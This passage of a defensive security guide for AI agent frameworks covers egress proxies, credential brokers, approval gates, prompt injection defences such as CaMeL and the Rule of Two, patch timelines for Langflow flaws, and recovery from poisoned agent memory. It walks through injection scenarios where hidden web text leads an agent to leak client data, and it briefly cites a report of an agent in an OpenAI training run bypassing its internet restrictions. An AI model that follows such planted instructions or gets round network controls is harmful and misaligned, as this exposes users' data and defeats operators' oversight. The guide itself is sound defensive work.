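| MaxClaw | 33 (16%) | 1 | 0 |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | 40 (20%) | 0 | 0 |
| OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | 50 (24%) | 4 | 3 |
| ArkClaw | 61 (30%) | 3 | 2 |
| KimiClaw | 84 (41%) | 2 | 0 |
| AutoClaw | 102 (50%) | 8 | 2 |
| QClaw | 113 (55%) | 12 | 12 |

Using the same model, Kimi K2.5, KimiClaw carried out 84 tasks and OpenClaw 50. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the frameworks, such as how readily each continues a task over several steps. Changing OpenClaw's model affected the total less, but GPT-5.4 mini refused every request to take credentials or send data out.

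Most of the tasks were direct commands, so these figures don't measure prompt injection. Many were requests an owner might reasonably make, such as showing the computer's network settings, so a low total is not always better. Only 15 tasks involved sending data out, so one different result would change a product's rate by almost seven percentage points. The table is still a good reason not to rely on refusals, which vary with the model and the product. A restriction outside the agent applies whichever model the operator chooses.

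### What OpenClaw users recommend

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) collects security advice from Reddit discussions of OpenClaw. The researchers found useful advice in 315 comments on 162 posts that described a security concern, and divided it into 543 suggestions.

| Strategy | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Limit what the agent can access | 27% |
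| Isolate it in a container or virtual machine | 17% |
| Log and monitor what it does | 14% |
| Check skills and plugins before installing them | 12% |
| Protect API keys and other secrets | 10% |
| Require a person's approval | 10% |
| Restrict network connections | 10% |

The shares show how often people gave each kind of advice, but nobody tested whether the advice works. People may recommend access limits most often because these limits are easy to explain. Network restrictions make up only a tenth of the advice, yet they can be decisive when an agent handles private files.

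Some of the reported harm involved no attacker. One user's agent got stuck repeating a failed step overnight and used about two million tokens, the units of text that providers bill for. A spending limit with the model provider would have capped the cost.

Akhond and colleagues argue that the large amount of do-it-yourself advice is a sign of weak built-in protection, and that frameworks should include these limits by default. Until they do, operators have to add the limits themselves.

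### A short list of destinations

Egress control limits which outside addresses a program may contact. In the strictest setup, the agent's sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy, which allows connections to a few approved destinations. An agent that maintains a code project might need to reach the model provider, the site that hosts the code and a package index. The proxy blocks everything else, so a hijacked agent can't send files directly to an attacker's server. The proxy also needs the address checks described earlier, because a permitted domain name can resolve to a private address.

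Press Trust of India reported in "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (September 2026) that a name-based network filter had failed in an OpenAI training run. Operators should therefore test their rules from inside the sandbox by trying to reach addresses that the proxy should refuse.

An attacker can also receive stolen data through a permitted site if anyone can open an account there. For example, the attacker might hide an instruction for the agent to upload a file to the attacker's project on a permitted code host, and include the password for it. To block this, the operator needs a proxy that can inspect the whole request, or a separate service that controls which account the agent uses.

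The firewall rules must cover every kind of traffic. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that QClaw's outgoing name lookups went unchecked, although lookups can carry small amounts of data. The firewall should therefore block the agent's lookups as well as its direct connections.

The main drawback of limiting an agent to a list of approved destinations is reduced flexibility. A coding agent may work well with three destinations, but an agent that researches unfamiliar topics can't. The list also needs updating when a site starts loading its files from a new address. An operator who gets tired of updating it may permit a whole cloud storage domain, where an attacker can also rent space.

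### Credentials the agent never sees

An operator can limit a credential to a few operations and set it to expire soon. One Reddit user quoted by Akhond and colleagues recommends giving the agent its own GitHub token that can only create pull requests, which are proposed changes for someone else to accept. An attacker who steals that token can't change the project directly.

It is safer still to keep the credential outside the agent. In their tests, Wang, Gao and colleagues saw agents print a private login key and an access token in full. An agent can't reveal a key it has never had. A small program called a credential broker makes this possible:

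1. The agent sends the broker a request with no key in it.
2. The broker checks the destination and the operation against the operator's rules.
3. It removes any credential that the agent has added, inserts the real one and forwards the request.
4. It returns the reply to the agent, without the key.

The third step also prevents the upload to an attacker's account, because the broker replaces the attacker's password with the operator's credential. This works only if the agent can't reach the site directly.

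A broker can't determine why an agent made a request, so if its rules let the agent read every customer record, a hijacked agent can read them all without having access to the key. Giving the credential a short lifetime doesn't prevent this, because the broker keeps renewing it. Even a narrow permission may allow more than its name suggests. For example, on some projects, a new pull request automatically starts tests that have access to other secrets.

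The broker is another program to maintain, and an attacker who takes it over gets all the keys. Some services offer only full-access keys, so the broker's rules are the only limit. Short-lived credentials can expire during a long task.

### Reading without writing

Many tasks require an agent to read a lot and change very little. An email assistant, for example, could have permission to read messages and save drafts but not to send or delete anything. A coding agent could read a whole project but write only to one output folder. The operator should enforce these limits through separate accounts, credentials or folder permissions, because the model may not follow instructions.

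Limiting which files the agent can write to also makes it harder for an attack to persist. HiddenLayer's test program could influence later chats because it could edit a file that OpenClaw adds to every system prompt. If the operator makes such files read-only for the agent and any process it starts, a hijacked session can't leave instructions there for the next one.

Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks if the agent can still contact outside addresses. Fetching a web page sends the full URL to the site's owner, and a hijacked agent can put private text in that URL. Fetching can also change things, such as when a link in an email confirms an order or cancels a subscription.

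These restrictions make the agent somewhat less convenient. It can't save what it has learned about the user's preferences or install a skill it needs, and someone has to review and send its drafts.

### Asking a person first

The framework can require human approval before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message, making a payment, deleting data, publishing something or installing software. The approval request should show the recipient and the full content directly from the tool call, because a hijacked model can write a misleading summary. Approval should cover only that exact call and lapse if anything in it changes.

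Software that asks users for approval can be faulty. GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026) describes programs connected to OpenClaw that could automatically approve requests for risky tools without enough user involvement. Akhond and colleagues mention another OpenClaw problem, in which users couldn't easily see what they were approving. The developers fixed it by listing pending actions in the Control UI and requiring explicit approval.

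A person can also approve a harmful action that looks normal, such as an email to a plausible address with the wrong attachment. Checking the agent's final answer doesn't replace checking the action, because an attack may leave no trace in the answer.

Requiring approval slows an agent down, and one that works overnight may have to wait until morning. Too many requests also lead people to turn on automatic approval, as happened with command filters. It makes sense to let the agent do anything harmless or easily reversible inside its sandbox without asking, and to require approval only for actions with effects outside it.

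### A research agent that can't leak its files

Suppose a consultant uses an agent to compare public market reports with confidential client files. The agent can search the web, open any page and read the client files. A page in its search results contains a hidden instruction to find the client's price list and open an address on the attacker's web server that includes the prices. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker can read the prices in the server's log.

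The consultant can stop the attack by removing any one of three permissions. Removing the agent's email tool wouldn't help, because the attack uses only the page-fetching tool.

| Permission removed | What a hidden instruction could still do | What the consultant loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the web | Little, unless a client file contains hostile text | The market reports |
| Reading client files | Send out the request itself and what the agent found online | The comparison |
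| Contacting outside addresses while client files are available | Distort the comparison | New searches during the comparison |

The third is the one to remove, because the agent can still do its job in two stages:

1. A web session collects the market reports and saves them as plain text. It has no access to the client folder.
2. A new session in a separate sandbox reads the saved text and the client files. Its only network connection goes to the model provider, and the framework controls that connection.

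The hidden instruction may survive in the saved text, and the model may try to follow it in the second session. But that session has no way to send anything to the attacker, regardless of how well the model resists injection.

If the program that displays the answer automatically loads pictures from the web, a picture's address could still carry the price list out, so the program should show plain text. A link's address could do the same, so the consultant shouldn't open links in the answer. The second session also mustn't save files where a later web session can read them.

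If the comparison raises a new question, the consultant has to start another web session and write the search themselves. This is slower, but it lets a person decide which words from the confidential work reach the internet.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two (2025) turns this reasoning into a general guideline. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
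- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should have a person supervising it or another reliable check. The consultant's web session has the first and third, and the comparison has the first and second.

The rule is a minimum safeguard. An agent that reads messages from strangers and can edit a company's public website satisfies it if the agent has no access to private data, but a hidden instruction could still make the agent deface the site. Applying the rule to each session separately also fails if the sessions share a memory, because private data from one can then reach another that has internet access.

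### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Splitting work into separate sessions is a simple way to keep untrusted text away from the agent's powers. Researchers have also designed agents that keep the two apart within a single task. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes one called CaMeL, which uses two models and a program that enforces the rules between them.

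Suppose a user asks the agent to find a hotel's address on its website and add it to their travel notes. One model sees only this request and writes a short program that fetches the page, extracts the address and adds it to the notes. A second model reads the page, but it has no tools and can only return the address. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a security policy.

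A hidden instruction on the hotel's page can make the second model return a false address, but it can't add a step to the program. CaMeL's provenance record is stronger than the label OpenClaw puts in front of messages because code enforces it. Someone still has to write the security policy, and the agent may have to ask the user when a value from a web page would determine where private data goes.

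*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it limits untrusted text | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Any task that depends on what it finds |
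| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Changing the plan along the way |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Details that don't fit the answer format |
| Dual model | One model plans without seeing untrusted text, and another reads it without tools | Decisions based on the text's meaning |
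| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Tasks that nobody can specify beforehand |
| Context minimisation | The framework removes text from the prompt when the agent no longer needs it | Later use of that text |

The patterns protect different things. With a fixed plan, for example, a web page can't make the agent send an unplanned email, but it may still influence the wording of a planned one. A developer therefore has to check the values passed to each call as well as the list of calls.

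### Do these designs survive adaptive attacks?

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests defences more realistically by having a language model rewrite the attacks. The model receives feedback on which earlier instructions worked, guesses what kind of defence is in place and writes a new version, all without access to the agent's internals. Each instruction has to work across several user requests, since a real attacker rarely knows what the user will ask.

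One study compared ten defences on five models. Some filtered hostile text, some marked it in the prompt, and others limited what the agent could do. On an agent using GPT-4o mini, five defences kept the success rate of the fixed attacks close to zero, but only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, did so against the rewritten attacks. PIGuard, a filter, blocked every fixed attack on that agent, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time.

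This result supports limiting actions, but it comes from an old, small model and an attacker who didn't know which defence was in use. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* warns that researchers have mostly tested action limits against fixed attacks, as they once tested filters. An attacker who knows the rules can look for harmful actions that the rules permit. Ma, Li and colleagues also found that most of the defences either left the agent insecure or made it considerably less useful.

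In the test, attacks succeeded far more often when the user asked the agent to do whatever a message said than when the request named a specific action. Some of the more specific requests also gave the details, such as paying a certain sum to a certain account, while others left the details to a document, as in "pay this bill".

Vague requests are a problem for every design that fixes the plan in advance, because the agent has to take the plan from the untrusted message. Users can reduce the risk by first asking the agent to list the tasks in the message, with no permission to act on them, and then telling it in their own words which ones to do.

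## How should an operator patch and recover?

Restrictions limit the damage from a flaw, but the operator still has to remove it and find out whether anyone has used it. The work is best done in this order:

1. List every framework, plugin and MCP server, with its version.
2. Find out which of them other people can reach.
3. Rank them by whether attackers are exploiting a flaw in them and by the credentials they hold.
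4. Contain the most urgent ones.
5. Update them.
6. Test the fix and the agent's normal work.
7. Look for signs of an intrusion.
8. Replace the credentials.

An operator should contain the server before updating it, because containment is quicker and works even if nobody has released a fix. If there is already evidence that credentials were stolen, the operator should revoke them as soon as the server is contained.

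### How quickly attackers reached Langflow

Two of the Langflow flaws described earlier show how much time operators may have for patching. CVE-2026-33017 let strangers run code through a public flow, and CVE-2026-5027 let uploaders use a file's name to control where it was saved.

| Event in 2026 | Public flows | File upload |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 17 March | 27 March |
| First known attack | 18 March | 20 May |
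| Listed as exploited by VulnCheck | 19 March | 8 June |
| Added to CISA's KEV catalog | 25 March | Not by mid-August |
| Deadline for US federal agencies | 8 April | None |
| First stable release with the fix | 15 April | 15 April |

The Sysdig Threat Research Team (*CVE-2026-33017*, 2026) recorded the public-flow attacks on decoy servers running vulnerable copies of Langflow. The advisory appeared at 20:05 UTC on 17 March, and the first attack came 20 hours later, at 16:04 the next day. The researchers found no public exploit on GitHub then and concluded that attackers had worked from the advisory's text. By 20:55, an attacker was copying environment variables, where Langflow servers often keep API keys and database passwords. Six IP addresses attacked the decoys within 48 hours, but they probably belonged to only two attackers.

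SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* and GCVE's copy of the KEV entry both date CISA's listing to 25 March. Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) confirms that federal civilian agencies had until 8 April to comply. This deadline fell a week before the stable release of Langflow 1.9.0, so agencies had to restrict access, install a development build or stop using the product. CISA allows for this in its entry, which calls for mitigations and requires agencies to discontinue the product only if there are none.

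Operators had more time to fix the upload flaw. The Hacker News reports, citing Tenable, that the fix came out in version 1.9.0 on 15 April. VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited on 8 June, 54 days later. However, *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) traces a break-in on one of VulnCheck's decoys to 20 May, 35 days after the fix, when the decoy had been online for eight days. An operator who searched the logs only from 8 June could therefore miss an earlier break-in.

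### What a weekly update costs

Suppose an operator updates a server at the same time every week. A flaw becomes public at a random moment, and attacks begin 20 hours later. The average exposure follows from the time left until the next update:

```
T = 168 hours between updates
a = 20 hours from disclosure to the first attack
W = hours from disclosure to the next update,
    with every value from 0 to T equally likely

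Exposure = W − a if W is greater than a, otherwise 0

Chance of any exposure:      (T − a) / T = 148 / 168 = 88%
Average length if exposed:   (T − a) / 2 = 74 hours
Average over all cases:      0.881 × 74  = 65 hours
```

The calculation assumes that a working fix is available at disclosure, that the update takes no time, that attackers reach this server as soon as attacks begin, and that the operator does nothing in between. Changing these assumptions can greatly change the result.

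| Situation | Average exposure |
|---|---|
| Weekly updates | 65 hours |
| Daily updates | 20 minutes |
| Updates every 30 days | 340 hours, or 14 days |
| Weekly updates, with attacks starting at disclosure | 84 hours |
| Weekly updates, with the fix arriving 29 days after disclosure | 760 hours, or 32 days |

The last row matches the public-flow flaw, which wasn't fixed in a stable release until 29 days after the advisory. Even a server updated hourly would have been exposed for four weeks. Blocking outside access within 20 hours would have avoided that exposure, so someone needs to watch for advisories and have permission to disconnect a server, including at weekends.

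The 20-hour figure comes from one flaw that was unusually easy to exploit, since it took a single request and no login. The first known attack on the upload flaw came almost eight weeks after disclosure. But an operator can't tell in advance how soon a new flaw will be attacked, and organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch, according to Sysdig. Sysdig sells tools for detecting attacks on running systems, so it has a commercial reason to stress that patching is too slow, though its timestamps don't depend on that argument.

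### Making the list

Many companies don't know how many agent tools they run. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, quoted by The Stack (2026), says teams often set up tools like Langflow for a demonstration and leave them on a public address with nobody responsible for updates. Occasional scans miss these servers because developers start and stop them on their own schedule. Sherlock recommends scanning continuously and giving each server an owner.

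For each product, the list should record:

- its version, and how someone installed it
- the addresses and ports where it listens
- the credentials and data it can reach
- where it keeps its memory and saved conversations
- who is responsible for it.

The list also has to include the libraries inside each product. TechRadar's *Worrying open-source security issue 'BadHost' could affect millions of AI agents* describes a flaw in Starlette, a Python web library used in many agent services, that could make a security check run on the wrong path (CVE-2026-48710). Starlette 1.0.1 fixed the flaw, but someone who installed an MCP server may not know whether it uses Starlette. Package managers can list these indirect dependencies, for example with `npm ls --all` for JavaScript packages.

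Operators should follow the advisories of every project on their list, because some flaws have no CVE. *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, 2026) reports two such flaws in packages for Laravel, a PHP web framework. One was an SSRF flaw in the AI package, which fetched files from client-supplied addresses without checking the addresses.

### Finding what is reachable, and what comes first

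The best way to test whether a server is reachable is to connect from another network. The server's own settings can mislead because a proxy or container may expose it. Operators should also check programs that listen only on the local machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes a project board for the coding agent Cline that listened on 127.0.0.1 but never checked which website a connection came from. Any page the developer visited could send text to the agent's terminal. Version 0.1.66 fixed the flaw.

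A server that can be reached from the internet isn't always vulnerable. Censys counted about 7,000 exposed Langflow servers in June, but some weeks later Reiter and colleagues could see only hundreds that were still vulnerable. The other servers still need a login, and their operators still need to install updates promptly.

The most urgent cases are reachable servers with a flaw that attackers already use. CISA's catalog is a good place to start, but it lags behind other sources. Reiter and colleagues list twelve Langflow flaws that VulnCheck considers exploited, of which CISA had included only six. Its delay on those six ranged from zero to 157 days. VulnCheck sells this kind of information, and its standard of evidence may be lower than CISA's. Even so, an operator should treat a listing in either source as a reason to act.

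Among servers with similar flaws, operators should first patch those that hold the most powerful credentials. A test copy of Langflow that holds a model API key with a spending limit can wait longer than one that holds the password to a customer database, even if both have the same CVSS score.

Official records can also be out of date about fixes. MITRE's *Langflow* (2026) shows that the upload flaw's record was published and last updated on 27 March, but a fix came out in April. If a record lists no fix, the operator can check the project's own release notes and advisories next.

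### Containing a server and updating it

To contain an attack, the operator should cut off the attacker's access but keep the server, because deleting it at this stage would destroy evidence of what has already happened. The quickest general measure is a firewall rule that admits only a few known addresses. For the public-flow flaw, Sysdig also suggested blocking the vulnerable endpoint or turning off public flows, which would keep the rest of Langflow available to its users. The operator should block outgoing connections that the server doesn't need, since an intruder may already be inside.

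Before updating, the operator should back up the data and copy the logs. They should then install the version named in the maintainers' latest advisory and restart the program, because a running process keeps using the old code. If the program runs in a container, the operator has to download the new image and then replace the container.

The first version announced as fixed may still be unsafe, as happened with Langflow 1.8.2 and with the earlier fix for Langflow's file names. A version that does fix one flaw may also have another that is discovered later. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-19306* (2026), a file-reading flaw published in September affects every Langflow version from 1.0.0 to 1.11.2.

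PraisonAI, another agent framework, had an incomplete fix in its page-fetching tool. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55523* explains that the tool checked the first address but followed redirects to private addresses without checking them.

The firewall rule should stay in place until the operator has tested the fix, which doesn't require an exploit. For a missing login, the operator can call a harmless function without credentials and confirm that the server refuses. For a redirect flaw, they can set up a page that redirects to an internal test page containing nothing sensitive, and confirm that the server doesn't load the internal page. Each test confirms only that one route is closed, so it is sensible to keep unnecessary access blocked permanently.

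### Updates that break things, and flaws with no fix

An update that fixes a vulnerability can also break the agent. Before putting the new version into service, operators should therefore run their most important workflows on a test copy, using test credentials. If something fails, they can keep using the old version for a while, but only if outsiders can't reach it.

The AG-UI client is a recent example of both problems. This TypeScript library connects an application's interface to an agent and receives a stream of events while the agent works. CodeReport Global's *AG-UI Client CVEs* (2026) reports that five CVEs appeared on 1 November 2026, all affecting versions 0.0.1 to 0.0.58.

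| Flaw | CVSS score | Reported status | Temporary protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A redirect can expose information (CVE-2026-120233) | 5.3 | No released fix | Refuse redirects to another site |
| A large error message can use up memory (CVE-2026-120234) | 4.3 | No released fix | Limit the size of replies in a proxy |
| An unfinished event stream can use up resources (CVE-2026-120235) | 4.3 | Fixed in 1.0.0 | Update |
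| The client doesn't properly check events in a binary format (CVE-2026-120236) | 6.3 | Fixed in 1.0.0 | Update |
| A pause with no time limit can stall the agent (CVE-2026-120237) | 4.3 | No released fix | Cancel any pause without a deadline |

These details need checking against the official CVE records before anyone relies on them. CodeReport Global, a small site, says it used official records for the affected versions and scores of only two of the five flaws, CVE-2026-120233 and CVE-2026-120235. It took the status of all five from a report by the security company Brandefense. The site also says that fixes for three flaws are still waiting for the maintainers to accept them, although the affected range ends at 0.0.58, which would normally imply that version 1.0.0 is safe. Until the maintainers clarify this, it is safer to assume that the current version, 1.0.3, still has those three flaws.

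Version 1.0.0 also changes the protocol between the client and the agent, including the order in which the client receives snapshots of the agent's state. The update might install without an error and still cause an application to show users outdated information. CodeReport Global recommends testing ordinary runs as well as broken streams, malformed events and oversized error messages.

The site's sample code for the redirect flaw isn't sufficient because, much like PraisonAI's tool, it checks the agent's address before the request but not where a redirect leads. The developer also has to configure the request to fail if the server sends a redirect, or route it through a proxy that rejects redirects.

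Some flaws will never be fixed, such as Plugin4Shell in Gemini CLI. The operator can contain the product indefinitely, replace it or stop using it. Permanent containment suits a tool that works without outside access, but later flaws in that product will also go unfixed. Replacement is usually better for software that holds important credentials or has to accept messages from strangers.

### Looking for an intruder

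Updating fixes the vulnerability but doesn't remove an attacker who has already exploited it. Sysdig and VulnCheck both set up decoys and watched what attackers did after breaking in, which gives operators some specific signs to look for.

| Where to look | What attackers did on the decoys |
|---|---|
| Processes started by the framework | Opened shells and ran a cryptocurrency miner |
| Outgoing connections | Sent data to unusual ports and connected to a chat server used for remote control |
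| Files the framework read | Searched for databases and settings files containing secrets |
| Scheduled tasks | Added a script that ran every hour |
| Storage that outlives the container | Left a second copy of their program |
| The system's audit log | Turned off the service that writes it |

In the break-in that Reiter and colleagues date to 20 May, the attacker's program collected credentials for only about 20 seconds, and a theft that brief is easy to miss. Another attacker entered a different decoy on 22 April through Langflow's old code-checker flaw and was still active more than two months later. By then, this attacker had turned off audit logging, exploited another Langflow flaw and used the decoy to scan for other targets.

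An intruder on the server can erase its logs, so a gap in them is itself a warning sign. Copies sent to another machine as the logs are written are more reliable, because the intruder can't easily erase them. The operator should also check usage records from model providers and cloud services for calls from unknown addresses, calls at odd hours or sudden increases in cost.

The operator should search the logs for signs of intrusion starting from the date the vulnerable version first became reachable, since someone may have found the flaw before its disclosure. If the logs don't go back that far, the operator can't rule out an intrusion.

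### Replacing credentials

Sysdig recommends replacing the credentials on any publicly exposed Langflow server, even without evidence of theft. This is sound advice for any reachable server with a flaw that lets strangers run code, because a 20-second theft leaves little trace. BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours* adds that the operator should isolate the server before replacing its keys. Otherwise an intruder could read the new ones.

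Credential replacement has several parts:

1. List every secret the server could read, including those in environment variables, settings files, databases and saved workflows. People sometimes paste passwords into conversations, so those count too.
2. Create new credentials from a different, clean machine, and give each one only the permissions it needs.
3. Put them on the repaired or rebuilt server.
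4. Cancel the old ones. Creating a new key usually leaves the old key working.
5. Check each connected service for accounts, keys or access rights that the attacker may have added with the stolen credentials.

If a key gives access to money or customer data, it may be better to cancel it at once and accept an outage.

Signing keys are easy to forget. A server uses them to create the tokens that show a user has logged in, so someone with a stolen signing key may be able to forge a token for any user, even after passwords are changed. The September flaw in Lutra Security's record exposed files that included Langflow's signing keys. It also sent the stolen file's contents to the configured model service in a prompt, so secrets might remain in that service's logs.

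### Ruflo: when an update isn't enough

Ruflo is an open-source program that coordinates groups of agents working through Claude Code or Codex. MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026) gives a flaw in the program's default Docker setup the maximum severity score of 10 (CVE-2026-59726). The setup's MCP bridge, which passes tool calls to other parts of the program, accepted calls without a login.

The Hacker News reports that the bridge offered 233 tools and listened on all network interfaces by default. One tool ran shell commands, so a single request from a stranger could take over the container. From there, an attacker could read users' conversations and the API keys for the model providers, start new agents at the owner's expense, and change the memory that guides later answers. The operator's firewall determined whether outsiders could reach the bridge.

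The security company Noma reported the flaw to Ruflo's maintainer, Reuven Cohen, on 30 June 2026, and Cohen released a fix within 24 hours. Version 3.16.3 makes the bridge listen only on the local machine by default, adds controls on the shell tool and requires a login for the database that stores conversations. The flaw was partly in a Docker settings file, so an operator who uses an edited copy of that file should check it by hand, because the copy may still open the old ports after the program is updated.

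No source reports a real attack on Ruflo. In its 9 July assessment, included in MITRE's record, CISA reported no known exploitation but said that attackers could automate the attack. OffSeq (2026), a vulnerability tracking service, also found no evidence of exploitation but warns that this doesn't prove a system is safe. It dates the first entry in a public exploit database to 125 days after the CVE appeared. Ruflo is therefore useful only as an example of what recovery would involve.

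An operator with an exposed installation should first close ports 3001 (the bridge) and 27017 (the database), save the evidence and replace every API key. Noma advises rebuilding the containers from a clean image, because an attacker with shell access could have hidden a program among Ruflo's files.

An intruder's files can survive a container rebuild if the operator reconnects the old storage. One attacker described by VulnCheck had left a copy of their program in such storage. The operator should connect new, empty storage and restore only the data the agent needs, leaving out programs, scripts and scheduled tasks. Settings files and installed skills should come from a trusted source because either can contain commands or instructions.

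The agent's memory is the hardest part to clean. Ruflo stores patterns from earlier work in a database called AgentDB and uses them to guide later tasks. Forkast notes that a software patch can't undo poisoning of this memory. The new version treats a false entry like any other saved pattern.

If the operator has a backup from before the bridge became reachable, restoring it is the simplest solution. The agent loses anything it has learned since then. Without a clean backup, someone has to inspect the entries:

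1. Export the memory to a machine where no agent can act on it.
2. Separate the entries written after the bridge became reachable. Timestamps help, but an attacker who could write to the database might have changed them.
3. Compare these entries with records of the tasks that should have produced them.
4. Look for commands, web addresses, package names, requests to ignore a rule, and advice that favours an unfamiliar service.
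5. Delete anything whose origin nobody can explain.

A person should make the final decision about each entry. A language model can help sort a large collection, but it should have no tools, because it might follow an instruction in the text it is reviewing.

Some poisoned entries will look reasonable. For example, a note recommending a software package could be a useful lesson from an earlier task or an attacker's way of getting malicious code installed later. If the memory is large and its history is unclear, deleting all of it is safer than trying to identify every false entry. The agent then has to relearn its owner's preferences, but this is usually a small loss compared with following an attacker's instructions. The operator should also check any work the agent did while its memory may have been poisoned, particularly code that is now in use and messages that asked other people to act.

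## How can developers find and repair these flaws earlier?

Developers of agent frameworks have often fixed a flaw in one place but left it in another. Langflow's developers checked file names in web addresses but missed those in form data, and 13 OpenClaw advisories concerned the same mistake about senders' names.

A call site is a place in the code that uses a particular function. If a program opens files at ten call sites and each has its own path check, fixing one check leaves the other nine unchanged. The person who reports a flaw usually demonstrates one route to it. A developer who tests only that route will see the test pass while the other routes stay open.

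### One check and one set of tests

Developers can avoid this by putting the check in a single function that every route has to use. For file access, that function should resolve the path, check it and open the file. The rest of the program should have no other way to open files for the model.

Components such as messaging adapters can't share all their code, because each chat platform works differently. They can still share tests. In this invented Python example, every adapter has to pass the same test of who may give the agent instructions:

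```python
import pytest

@pytest.mark.parametrize("adapter", every_adapter())
def test_only_the_account_id_counts(adapter):
    adapter.permit(account_id="1001")

    assert adapter.accepts(account_id="1001", name="Alice")
    assert adapter.accepts(account_id="1001", name="Alice B.")
    assert not adapter.accepts(account_id="2002", name="1001")
```

The first two assertions check that the permitted person can get in, even after changing their display name. The last checks that the adapter refuses a stranger who has copied the permitted account number into their own display name. `every_adapter()` should read the program's own list of adapters, so that the test covers new adapters automatically.

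A mistake in a shared check affects every component that uses it, so the check deserves more careful review than ordinary code. Repairing the mistake also fixes it in all of those components at once.

### What a good fix does

A good fix removes the cause of a flaw instead of blocking one form of the attack. Ma and colleagues give an example from LlamaIndex, which let a model write database queries and ran them in SQLite (CVE-2024-12911). SQLite has a command for attaching another database file, and an attacker could use it to create files on the server. An AI agent tried to repair the flaw by blocking queries that contained certain words, including "attach", but this also blocked harmless queries about a column with that name.

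LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's authorizer, a function that the database calls before it performs an action. Their version refuses the attach action however the query is worded, and still allows ordinary reads.

A patch can also fail because its check is in the wrong place. In ChuanhuChatGPT, the chat interface that displayed scripts from the model's output, an AI agent added a check to the code that normally prepares messages. Messages already prepared for display left that code early and skipped the check. The project's own fix cleans the text at the point of display, which every message passes through.

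When a check can't interpret its input, it should stop the operation with an error, which Langroid's filter failed to do. The error message should explain what the program blocked and why, because some blocked requests will be legitimate.

Developers also need tests for variants of the attack. Ma and colleagues wrote 429 security tests for the 116 flaws in LiLCVE. They started from a known attack on each flaw and changed its form so that it still exploited the same cause. They kept a variant only if it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the repaired one. They also collected 411 tests of normal functions, which had to pass on both versions.

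In any project, a developer should first run a new security test on the unpatched code, because a test that passes there isn't testing the flaw. The test then stays in the project as a regression test, which developers run after every change to catch the flaw if it returns.

### Writing rules from old advisories

Static analysis tools search source code without running it. Semgrep compares the code with templates, while CodeQL turns a program into a database that developers can query. Both come with rules for common flaws, but most cover ordinary web applications.

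Zhang and colleagues wrote additional rules for agent frameworks, based on the five trust boundaries and on past OpenClaw advisories. Their tool, ClawAudit, has 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries. One query looks for functions that build a file path from a value with a name such as "filename" and never check whether the path stays inside a permitted folder.

The researchers wrote the rules from 229 advisories published before 1 April 2026, then tested them once on 217 published later. This resembles real use, in which developers learn from old flaws to find new ones.

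Two measures describe how well such a tool works:

```
Recall    = known flaws the tool detects / all known flaws
Precision = correct alarms / all alarms
```

A tool with low recall misses many flaws, and one with low precision makes reviewers spend time on false alarms. A tool that flagged every line would have perfect recall but wouldn't help reviewers find the flaws.

| Tool | Recall with standard rules | Recall with ClawAudit added |
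|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

Just 47 well-chosen rules tripled the recall of Semgrep's standard set, which has about 2,815. The gain was especially large for symbolic link flaws. Across all 446 advisories, Semgrep's standard rules detected none of the 15 symbolic link flaws, and ClawAudit raised that to 13. Recall was similar on the earlier and later advisories, which suggests that the 47 rules describe recurring mistakes and not just the cases they came from.

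These recall figures are probably too high. The researchers counted an advisory as detected if the tool raised any alarm in a file that the fix changed, even if the alarm concerned something else. They applied the same standard to the original rules, but a tool that raises more alarms benefits more from it. A stricter test would also scan the repaired files, since an alarm that remains after the fix may be unrelated to the flaw.

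The test also covers only previously reported flaws in OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues expect many of the rules to work on similar agents but have not tested this.

### Why most of the alarms were false

Zhang and colleagues then scanned all of OpenClaw as of 5 June 2026, excluding test files from the results. Semgrep raised 3,473 alarms and CodeQL 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 alarms from each tool and judged three from each to be correct, a precision of 12%.

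With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for each tool runs from about 4% to 30%. The true precision may be towards the lower end, because the researchers spread their sample across the rules instead of drawing it at random from all alarms, and the rules that raised the most alarms produced no correct ones in the sample. An alarm counted as correct if the code matched the pattern described by the rule, even if an attacker had no way to exploit it.

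At ten minutes per alarm, checking Semgrep's results alone would take about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. Many false alarms arose because the rules rely on a variable's name to determine whether an attacker controls it, but a value called "filename" may come from a trusted setting. In other cases, the security check existed elsewhere in the program.

All six correct alarms came from narrow rules. One of these rules finds path checks that compare only the beginning of the text. A team could therefore start with the narrow rules and apply them to each proposed code change, where a few alarms are manageable.

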